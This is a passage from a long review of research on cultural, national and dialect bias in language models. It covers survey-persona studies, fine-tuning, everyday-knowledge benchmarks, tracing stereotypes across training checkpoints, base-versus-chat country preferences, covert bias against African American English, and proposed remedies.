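The shape of the answers can't explain Qwen's result, since China should have been the easiest country to match. Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8, even when given a Chinese persona. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that human feedback taught Qwen to give moderately positive answers about God because raters preferred them as safer, but they didn't test the base model. Qwen was also about a third of the size of the other two models, and a small model may follow the persona less closely. With only one model per country, the study can't separate the effect of a model's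 origin from that of its size.

Every prompt gave the model a persona from a stated country, so the study measures how well a model imitates people, not which values it expresses by default. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite a benchmark in which models stated a group's spread of opinion more accurately than they reproduced it through repeated answers, so asking for the spread directly might have given smaller distances.

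### Fine-tuning moved the error to other people

Czolgowski and Iyasele then tried to correct the five personas that each model matched worst, all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training examples were the same groups' most common answers to other survey questions, excluding all questions about religion. Training took less than 15 minutes per model.

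The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God. A negative number is an improvement.

| Personas | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five targets | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American personas | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak personas | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese personas | +50.2% | +27.6% |

All five of Bielik's targets improved, but 20 of the 23 Chinese personas got worse. After training, the five personas it did worst on were all Chinese people aged 50 or over. The average change across all personas outside the training set was small and not statistically significant, because gains for Slovak personas offset much of the loss for Chinese ones.

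The researchers take Bielik's improvement as a sign that it learned how certain Americans answer surveys. But they find that the training pushed its answers towards higher numbers for everyone, which would improve its match with religious Americans and Slovaks and worsen it with secular Chinese people. Qwen's results fit this pattern, even though it trained on Chinese answers. Its distance from the American personas shrank, and the answers of its worst Chinese persona moved further up the scale. Both models may have learned to give higher numbers without learning much about any culture.

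### Answers that change with the format

All these studies assume that a model has fairly stable values that a survey can measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with a number instead of the option's text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

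The researchers found similar problems in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote real cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the models rated them. The models' preferences depended on the number of points on the rating scale, whether the model played a hiring manager or a career coach, and, most of all, whether it had to explain its reasoning before giving a rating.

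Forcing the model to choose had the clearest effect. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries, using a four-point scale with no middle option, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time.

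This result shows that a forced choice alone can't establish a belief that some lives are worth more. The preference may still not be an accident of the format. As with overt and covert racial bias, GPT-4o might give a neutral answer when asked about its views but favour one country in a decision where neutrality isn't an option.

Khan and colleagues also tried to make the models answer like people from each country. The models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. After software optimised the prompts, they were still 1.9 times as far. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because a country's answer combines many people's answers and so tends towards the middle of the scale, while a model picks one option.

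Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, and their results held. Tao and colleagues had averaged over ten wordings, but these changed only the description of the respondent, such as "typical person" for "average human being", so averaging over them doesn't address the objection about option order. Khan and colleagues accept that surveys can work in particular cases and don't call the method invalid.

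The finding that models lean towards Western opinion is therefore better supported than any exact ranking of countries, because it has appeared with different questions, measures and models. A more specific claim, such as that a model is closest to Finland, needs more evidence. An auditor should ask each question with the options in both orders, include a neutral option, and report a difference between countries only if it is larger than the shifts that the format causes. Khan and colleagues also recommend publishing the test plan in advance, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result.

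Results also depend on which questions a test asks. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries using only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, both for people's answers and for models'. Czolgowski and Iyasele's results on the importance of God may therefore be weak evidence of the same models' views on work or the family.

### Everyday knowledge and manners

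Many more users ask a chatbot what to cook or how to behave as a guest than ask it to fill in a survey, and an auditor can test its answers to those questions directly.

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, wrote 500 questions about daily life, such as what preschool children commonly have as a snack. People from 16 countries and regions helped to write the questions, and usually five people from each place answered each one. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs. When asked in the local language, sixteen models, all now outdated, averaged 79% on the United States, 69% on Spain, 51% on Iran, 21% on northern Nigeria and 12% on Ethiopia.

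Part of this gap comes from language skills. For places with little online text, the models did better in English than in the local language. But language can't explain why GPT-4 scored 32 percentage points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, because it answered both sets of questions in Korean.

Models from outside the West tended to do well on their own region. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B had the best score on China, and a Korean company's model beat GPT-4 on North Korea. Local developers can evidently teach a model local facts, but Qwen's answers about God suggest that it doesn't necessarily learn local values as well. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) also concludes that even regional models lack cultural alignment.

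*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can apply a custom to a situation, which takes more than knowing the custom. It uses 2,633 short scenes based on etiquette from 75 countries. In one, a dinner guest eats everything on his plate to show that he enjoyed the meal, and the model has to say whether this was acceptable. The correct answer for Egypt is no, because leaving a little food there shows appreciation of the host's generosity. The possible answers are yes, no and neutral, so guessing would score about 33%.

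| What the model is told | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 51% to 56% | Not tested |
| The country and a general value, such as respect for the host | 59% to 63% | 92% |
| The exact rule | 71% to 88% | 96% |

The best models scored higher on scenes from English-speaking countries than on scenes from African and Islamic countries. The human score of 92% comes from only 36 scenes, judged by students from India, China and South Korea.

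Some of the models' errors have little to do with culture. Even when given the exact rule, the models were right on only 42% of the neutral scenes, in which the rule doesn't apply. In one of these scenes, a man shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the rule is about complimenting food. The official answer is "neutral", but a sensible person could say that sharing lunch is acceptable. Another limitation is that GPT-4 wrote the scenes from an Australian guide that records only each country's dominant customs.

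A model may also recognise a user's culture but not adapt its answers to it, as the title of *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) suggests. Testing for this requires examining the model's answers to questions that aren't about culture.

### Writing suggestions that move people towards American style

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The instructions to GPT-4o didn't mention a country, but its first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas.

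Suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average score on a measure of similarity in meaning and style from 0.48 to 0.54. Indians' texts written with suggestions moved toward Americans' texts written without them (an effect size of 0.22) more than Americans' texts with suggestions moved toward Indians' texts without them (0.12), so the Indian writers seem to have changed more.

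The change is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic and treated the resulting 6,960 pairs as independent, although they came from only 118 people. Indian participants also took more of their text from GPT-4o (53%, compared with 42% for Americans), which could explain why their writing changed more. The suggestions also made texts within each country more alike, so some of the convergence comes from everyone using the same tool.

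The requests for leave are stronger evidence of a change in style, since they contain no national dishes or festivals. Without suggestions, a classifier correctly identified whether an Indian or an American had written the request 83% of the time. With suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

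The effect on what people chose to write about was less clear. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without them did. The share writing about Christmas hardly differed between the two groups. The texts about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, differed mainly in detail. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family and honouring cows. Another, with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended with "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday.

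## Finding the training stage where a bias enters

If a finished model rates AAE writers as less intelligent or treats American opinion as common sense, its developer needs to know which training stage to change. Hiring different raters won't help much if the model learned the association before any rater saw its answers, nor will better web text if the example answers are the cause. To find the stage, an auditor can run the same test on several versions of one model.

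### Running one test at every stage

The auditor needs the base model, the version fine-tuned on example answers, the version after preference training, and the final model. Developers of open models often release only the first and the last. AI2 also publishes intermediate versions of its OLMo models, called checkpoints, together with the training data.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used these checkpoints to trace a preference for harmless options. This preference is not a social bias, but the study illustrates the method. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference stayed flat through fine-tuning on example answers and jumped during DPO. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages without acquiring it. The Instruct model's DPO data ranked chat answers, while the Think model's data ranked the outputs of a strong reasoner above those of a weak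 one. An auditor who finds the right stage therefore still has to examine the data used in it.

The auditor must also check that the test can detect bias in a base model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that early OLMo 2 checkpoints often gave no valid answer to BBQ's multiple-choice questions. The two smaller models also strongly preferred particular answer letters. BBQ spreads its stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, so a model that always answers "A" gets a bias score near zero, whatever stereotypes it has learned.

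A simple safeguard is to add control questions in the same format, such as which of two countries has more people. If the base model does no better than chance on those, a neutral score on the bias questions is uninformative.

### Stereotypes in the first 7% of pretraining

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older open model family. They used two sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which don't require a model to answer anything. One pair is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length.

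In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. A finer series of early checkpoints shows how soon the rise began. These are its scores on CrowS-Pairs:

| Training step | All pairs | Class and occupation | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 47% | 38% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 49% | 30% | 27% |
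| 5,000 | 54% | 65% | 40% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 64% | 49% | 35% |
| 20,000 | 58% | 71% | 51% | 41% |

By step 20,000, about 1% of the way through pretraining, the model already preferred the stereotyped sentence in 71% of the pairs about class and occupation.

The untrained model in the first row has learned nothing about religion, yet it scored 21% on the religion pairs instead of 50%. This is probably because an untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the adjusted score depends on how the tokenizer splits each sentence. The change since step 0 is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%.

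To find out where the preferences came from, the researchers measured how often the words in each pair occurred near each other in a sample of the model's own training corpus. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂( P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) )

Here P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. If "Italy" and "lazy" occurred together twice as often as expected by chance, their PMI would be 1. If "Italy" and "diligent" occurred together half as often as expected, their PMI would be −1. The difference of 2 would be the corpus's bias towards the stereotype.

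At the start of training, this difference did not correlate with the model's preferences. From step 2,000 the correlation was significant on both benchmarks, even with controls for word frequency and sentence length, and it stayed fairly stable through post-training. The model seems to have learned to associate "lazy" with certain nationalities in the same way it learned other word associations. But this evidence is only a correlation, because nobody retrained the model without the stereotyped passages.

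### Twenty-five corpora and ten random seeds

If stereotypes come from the corpus, a different corpus might produce fewer of them. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that AI2 trained on different mixtures of open web corpora. On StereoSet, a model trained only on the Dolma corpus scored 61.0% and one trained only on DCLM-Baseline scored 61.9%. A mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored 63.5%, higher than either. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

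Quality filtering had no consistent effect either. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

Many of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also examined ten copies of a Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The copies' overall scores had standard deviations of 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. The comparison included only one model for each of the 25 corpora, so a two-point gap between two corpora is weak evidence of a real difference. Scores for small categories are even less reliable. The physical appearance score, which is based on 72 pairs, varied by 19 points between seeds, or 14 pairs.

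All 25 corpora were also broadly similar, consisting mostly of English web text. The results suggest that reshuffling such collections won't remove stereotypes, but they don't rule out an effect from a corpus with very different authors.

### What post-training left in place

Yahia and colleagues then used activation patching to find out whether post-training changes the parts of a model that produce a stereotyped preference. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. The method has three steps:

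1. Run both sentences in a pair normally and save the activations.
2. Add random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", to disrupt the preference.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved activation put back, and measure how much of the preference returns.

The result is a ratio:

share restored = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

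A share of 1 means that this one activation restores the whole preference. The researchers measured this share in small base and post-trained models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The same layers mattered before and after post-training. Activations from the base model restored about as much of the preference in the post-trained model as its own activations did, and the reverse was also true.

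The strength of the preferences changed modestly. Stereotypes about professions strengthened by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen, but weakened by 9% in Llama. Racial stereotypes weakened slightly in all three.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies have to act during pretraining. Their tests don't fully support this, because they measure how probable a sentence is as text, whereas users usually see an assistant's answers. An assistant might refuse to call Italians lazy even though "lazy" remains the more probable word. The patching experiments also used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved dialect.

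### Seven models and 28 pairs of countries

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read short accounts of a dispute between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. The model then chose which country had acted more justifiably, and separately which had acted less justifiably.

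The researchers used 79 accounts and all 28 pairs of eight countries. They swapped the order of the countries and averaged the results to cancel out a preference for the first answer. A real preference should also reverse between the two questions, so they kept only the 31 accounts where it usually did.

The score is the log odds of choosing China over the other country, so zero is neutral. The table shows the results with English prompts. For Llama and Gemma, the base scores and changes are approximated from the study's other figures.

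| Model | Developer's country | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | United States | −0.2 | −0.96 | −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | −0.3 | −1.01 | −0.75 |
| Mistral | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |

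Qwen's odds in favour of China rose from slightly below even to about 18 to 1. The direction was the same with three other wordings of the question, and about half of the preference remained when Qwen was instructed to answer as neutrally as possible. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland.

All the models except Yi, six of the seven, moved towards what the researchers treat as the developer's side. But GLM and Baichuan ended near neutral, so only Qwen clearly favours China. Mistral counts as taking its developer's side only because it opposes China. In English, its chat model also disfavoured France (−1.46), though it favoured France when prompted in French (+0.45). Bladon and Bent call this the only such case, but in their table Gemma, an American model, scores higher for France in French (+0.57).

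Seven tosses of a fair coin would split six to one or more unevenly 12.5% of the time. A second test, which also accounts for the size of the changes, gave a probability of 3.2%.

Some of the seven comparisons are also doubtful. The Mistral base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, and the chat version gave them 9% in English, so both scores leave out most of what the models might write. GLM's base model was far less neutral than the others, and Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already been trained on instruction-style data. Without these two families, four of the five remaining models moved in the expected direction, but five coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time.

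Formatting also affected the count, because Yi's chat model tends to begin its answer with a bracket. Before the researchers accounted for this, Yi appeared to have moved towards China, which would have made all seven models fit the pattern.

The chat models also gave different results when Bladon and Bent asked them to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen then chose China and its opponent almost equally often, although its probabilities at the moment of choosing still leaned towards China (+0.84). Mistral and Gemma kept choosing against China.

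### Is it the humans?

The comparison does not show that the base models had no such bias or that people introduced it, though the title of Bladon and Bent's paper claims both.

Except for Mistral, the base models gave nearly all their probability to the two answer letters, so they responded in the right format. But a base model that ignored the story and chose by letter would do the same, and its score would average to zero over both orders of the countries. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have made an existing preference measurable instead of creating one. The control questions about population would help distinguish these explanations.

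The claim about people is even weaker, because the study has no information about who rated answers for any of the seven models. A chat model differs from its base model in its ratings, example answers, synthetic text, safety training and company policy, and the researchers say they can't tell which of these mattered or whether any developer intended the result. Chooi's comparison of two Llama models had the same problem.

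Post-training also uses a lot of data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified samples of the text used to train OLMo 3. Most documents at every stage were neither left- nor right-leaning. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the pretraining corpus, 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

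Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested the effect of example answers by training the same base models on two popular datasets. They had GPT-4o classify the models' answers to 550 questions about values as supportive, neutral or opposed. On immigration, a small Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 15 points more supportive after training on Alpaca, a machine-written dataset. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the dataset. Of the relevant answers, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these stances were a side effect.

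Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on standard datasets then changed very little, but their figures vary by algorithm. On climate change, support rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 with PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF) and 27 with SimPO (a relative of DPO). Still, they found that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style and rarely in stance, so a model can learn little about stance from them. When they wrote pairs of answers with opposite stances, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already tended to support it.

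Raters can therefore shift a model's values if the answers they compare express different values. It is unknown whether Qwen's raters saw such answers.

### Dialects, languages and opinions before and after

Ryan, Held and Yang followed nine models through post-training in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. To test dialects, they gave the models transcripts of a game in which one person describes a secret word and another guesses it. The speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian, and the models had to guess the word.

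The gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point in the base models to as much as 17 points after post-training. Most of the increase happened during fine-tuning on example answers. In one version of Mistral, accuracy rose by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed much less.

All groups gained, so post-training did not make the models worse for Indians or Nigerians. The base models were also too weak at the game to reveal much of a gap. They guessed only 5% to 8% of the words, so the gap could have been at most 8 points even if a model had failed on every Indian transcript. Post-training may have created the inequality, or it may have taught the models to play and so exposed a difference in how well they already understood each dialect.

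The language results also point to the example answers. Tülu 2 was meant to be an English assistant, but 13% of its example answers were in other languages. After post-training, it improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose example answers were 99.9% English, got worse at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine. Every post-trained model got worse at finding answers in Bengali passages, and only 71 of Tülu 2's examples were in Bengali.

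Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The Llama 2 base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while the chat model was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Both models were closer to American than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, but the gap grew from 0.3 points in the base model to 4.5 in the chat model for Jordan, and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The gap did not change reliably for Germany or Australia. The other models followed similar trends.

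Their last experiment shows that a biased reward model isn't necessarily the source of a language model's bias. They gave the Starling reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and ranked 181 countries by the scores it gave to answers naming them. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, this ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion. But the language model trained with this reward model ranked countries much as its Mistral base did, and its ranking had little correlation with the reward model's.

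The researchers suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during preference training, so the reward model's bias about countries had little effect. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which a reward changes the probabilities of answers to a particular request. Training on other requests may or may not carry over to that one. An auditor who finds a bias in a reward model, whether it came from raters or from the reward model's base model, should therefore test the trained model before concluding that it has the same bias.

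### Covert bias after preference training

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran the most direct test for AAE. They applied Hofmann and colleagues' matched-text test to Llama 3 8B before and after training it with three preference methods on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers.

The base model linked both the most insulting and the most flattering traits with AAE, and neutral traits with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, and neither did training for three times as long, using two other preference datasets, or using about 75,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAE. Mistral began with a different pattern, which also changed little. Associations with races mentioned by name changed more easily.

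DPO raised the average trait's probability following AAE, relative to its probability following standard English, by about 19%, but the contrast between extreme and neutral traits persisted. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on example answers, DPO changed the average score by less than a third as much. They conclude that fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases, though this conclusion is based on one model and one set of example answers.

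Almost every model in the study also linked AAE with low-prestige jobs when the tweets in the two dialects covered different subjects. So the link that Hofmann and colleagues found in GPT-2 and other models of its time hasn't disappeared, although the tweets' subjects could explain some of it.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary preference training doesn't remove covert bias as a by-product. They can't rule out that preference training could remove it, because the data were about harm in general and didn't reward treating AAE speakers fairly. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, so full training might have changed more. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more post-training, showed a flatter pattern, but nearly every trait was now more closely linked with standard English.

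### Associations and stances

The two camps mostly measured different things. Yahia and colleagues, like Barnhart and colleagues, measured associations, meaning which words a model gives high probability near a group's name or after a sentence in the group's dialect. Bladon and Bent, like Bhatia and colleagues, measured stances, meaning how a model answers when asked to take a side. Pretraining can establish a model's associations while post-training changes its stances.

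*Aligned but Blind* (2025) found both patterns when comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. In the explicit test, the model accepted or rejected statements linking Black people with something negative, and the share it accepted fell from 49.6% before post-training to 8.1% after. In the implicit test, the model assigned the words "black" and "white" to negative and positive terms, which an unbiased model would split evenly. The share of biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An auditor would need both tests to see that post-training reduced explicit bias but increased implicit bias.

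The base model's 49.6% may not reflect bias, since a model that accepted or rejected statements at random would score 50%. But *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found a similar split in two smaller Llama models, where explicit bias fell as training went on and implicit bias stayed about the same.

The results for the invented countries suggest how pretraining and post-training can combine to produce a bias. Qwen could favour Zhaodong only if it had learned that the name sounds Chinese, most likely from its pretraining corpus. Post-training may then have added a preference to that association. If so, Yahia and colleagues are right that the associations form early, and Bladon and Bent are right that a chat model can show a preference that its base model did not. Testing this properly would require running both kinds of test, with control questions, at every checkpoint from early pretraining to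 the final model.

### An experiment to isolate the raters

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, offer a good template for separating causes. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers, with three random seeds for every combination. They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same example answers did. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by example answers 0.03, so neither explained much of the variation. The two bases differed in design and size as well as in their corpora.

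That experiment had no raters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came closer by using American survey answers to represent groups with different politics, education or religion. They varied one group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100% and kept the rest of the training the same. On questions that the training covered, models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the examples. A second round of training on example answers, split about evenly between the groups, removed an existing preference, but an evenly split round of DPO left it almost unchanged. Smaller models also picked up a preference when they were trained on a biased model's answers to ordinary tasks, even though none of the tasks were opinion questions.

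Researchers could isolate the effect of real raters by extending the proposed comparison in which Nigerian and American raters judge the same pairs of answers. They would train one model on each group's choices, using the same base model, example answers and settings, so that only the choices differed. The Stanford experiment with PRISM lacked this control because people in each country judged answers to their own questions.

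The pairs would have to differ in formality, dialect or values, because raters can't pass on a preference about something that never varies. The researchers should also split all the raters at random into two groups and train a model on each group's ratings. The difference between those models would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

Repeating the experiment with a second base model and a second set of example answers would make eight combinations, or 24 models with three random seeds each. Pretraining would be the main cause if the models differed mainly by base model, and the raters would be the main cause if the models differed by rater group on both base models. Keeping the same raters but changing their written instructions would measure the effect of company policy. Another version could replace the raters with an AI judge.

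A university lab can afford to train 24 small models. The ratings would cost more, but they would also show how much the groups' tastes differ.

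## Reducing the bias and checking that it worked

Once developers know which stage introduces a bias, they know where to intervene, but they still need to decide what the model should do instead. A model that penalises AAE could learn to reply in AAE, or it could keep replying in Standard English and treat AAE speakers as well as anyone else. Developers have to choose between these goals first because they need different training data and different tests.

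### One default, several views or adaptation

A single default gives everyone the same kind of answer. This is predictable and easy to test, because two requests with the same meaning should get equally good replies. But no default is neutral. Every reply has to be in some variety of English, and even a reply like "only you can decide whether to follow your parents' wishes" puts individual choice first.

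An answer can instead set out what people with different values might do. That suits a question about parents and careers, though the answer gets longer and someone has to decide which views to include. It doesn't help with dialect, since a user asking about theatre tickets needs the advice in only one variety of English.

The remaining option is to adapt to the user. The case for this is strongest when a model drafts or continues a user's own message, because Standard English would replace the user's voice in a text that carries their name. Adaptation can also make the model's values more representative, as it did when Tao and colleagues named Jordan in the prompt. But the model has to guess who the user is and may produce a caricature, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did when Fleisig and colleagues asked them to imitate dialects.

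In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they wanted from a language model in seven situations, including customer service, email and text messages. Most wanted either Standard English or the option to switch between it and AAE. They preferred Standard English for email, and were more open to the model adapting automatically in text messages. Another 228 Black Americans judged AAE written by three models that had been shown real examples, and found it about as authentic as transcribed human speech and neither mocking nor offensive.

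In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) found that AAE speakers were less enthusiastic about an agent that used AAE than about one that used Standard English. The 498 participants answered difficult questions about short videos, with suggestions from both agents. They trusted the standard agent more (an effect size of 0.19), accepted its suggestions slightly more often (0.12), and preferred it when asked to choose (0.44). Some found the AAE agent relatable, but one said it "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of someone who isn't Black programming an AI to talk that way.

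The two studies tested different things. The AAE agent used a few stock phrases that GPT-4 had translated, in a factual task where people may expect formality. The models in the other study continued real interviews and tweets. The medium may matter too. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), chatbots that wrote in AAE did no better with AAE speakers than standard ones did, but users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations.

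A model can adapt to a user without copying everything the user does. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared replies written the way a user might write with replies designed for an assistant. In comments on the Irish and Scottish versions, speakers called the user-like replies too colloquial or informal, and one said a model shouldn't copy "ye" or "youse".

These results favour replying to AAE speakers in Standard English by default and letting them change that setting. Whatever the setting, the model still has to understand AAE and judge its speakers fairly.

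### Where each remedy acts

| Remedy | What it changes | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text or loosening filters | What the base model learns to predict | Developers who pretrain models |
| Widening the rater pool | Whose choices enter the preference data | Developers who collect preferences |
| Varying the answers raters see | What those choices can reveal | Developers who collect preferences |
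| Keeping disagreement in the reward | How conflicting choices combine | Developers who train with a reward |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Anyone who has the weights |
| Steering | The model's activations as it runs | Anyone who has the weights |
| Prompting and review | The instructions and the number of drafts | Any user |

Elle found gaps between dialects in tokenization, pretraining, post-training and everyday use, so one remedy may not be enough. During pretraining, a text in African American English and its standard version changed the model's weights less similarly than two unrelated standard texts did. More standard text on the same subjects may therefore be a poor substitute for text in the dialect.

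### Adding text and loosening filters

*BERnaT* (2025) examines how non-standard text affects Basque encoders, which are models that analyse text instead of writing it. The researchers trained some on standard Basque, such as news and Wikipedia, some on a more diverse corpus, and some on both. Including non-standard text helped with social media, dialects and historical documents. Larger models did best with both corpora, but smaller ones did better when trained on only one, so developers of small models may have to choose which users to serve best.

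In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), adding languages to the training data did not make models worse at English when the amount of English text stayed the same. But the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, so each new language left less room for the other non-English ones. Giving very rare languages a larger share also brought in noisy text, which lowered performance. *UberWeb* (2026) reports that improving the non-English half of the data raised English test scores in 12 of 13 bilingual models, with an average gain of 1.2%.

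When a language has too little training text, developers can have a model write more, but the new text may repeat old stereotypes. *BhashaKritika* (2025) tested this in synthetic Hindi text by measuring how closely words for social groups were associated with particular attributes. Effect sizes for caste bias ranged from 0.56 to 1.09. A small attempt to remove religious bias from textbook-style text lowered the effect size only from 1.34 to 1.29. But in another comparison, the synthetic text was less biased than the documents it was based on (1.14 against 1.43), so synthetic text doesn't always make stereotypes worse.

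Loosening filters costs less than paying speakers for new writing and recordings, but it lets in more abuse and recovers little natural AAE.

### Why more raters are not enough

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is the largest attempt so far to widen the rater pool. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, and many of those over 55 needed help by video call. Even so, 69% of the Indian raters were men and about 82% had finished post-secondary education. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

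In a survey they ran before collecting these data, the researchers found a problem that better recruitment could not solve. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the usual answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B.

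Most of the requests concerned the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A person's score on an axis was the average of their choices, with 0 for traditional or survival values, 0.5 for balanced ones and 1 for secular or self-expressive ones. In every country, people's scores were spread across the whole map. Most of the variation was between people in the same country, so a model for each country would still not suit many people.

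The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely in English. Nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of the people's scores.

The 41% probably understates how well the usual answers suit people. The main analysis excluded every case where someone chose Llama's answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. That left the average American with only about three choices per axis, so some of the spread in people's scores is noise. When the researchers restored the excluded choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, but people still varied widely between traditional and secular values.

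There is better evidence that the models' answers vary too little. When a model wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time.

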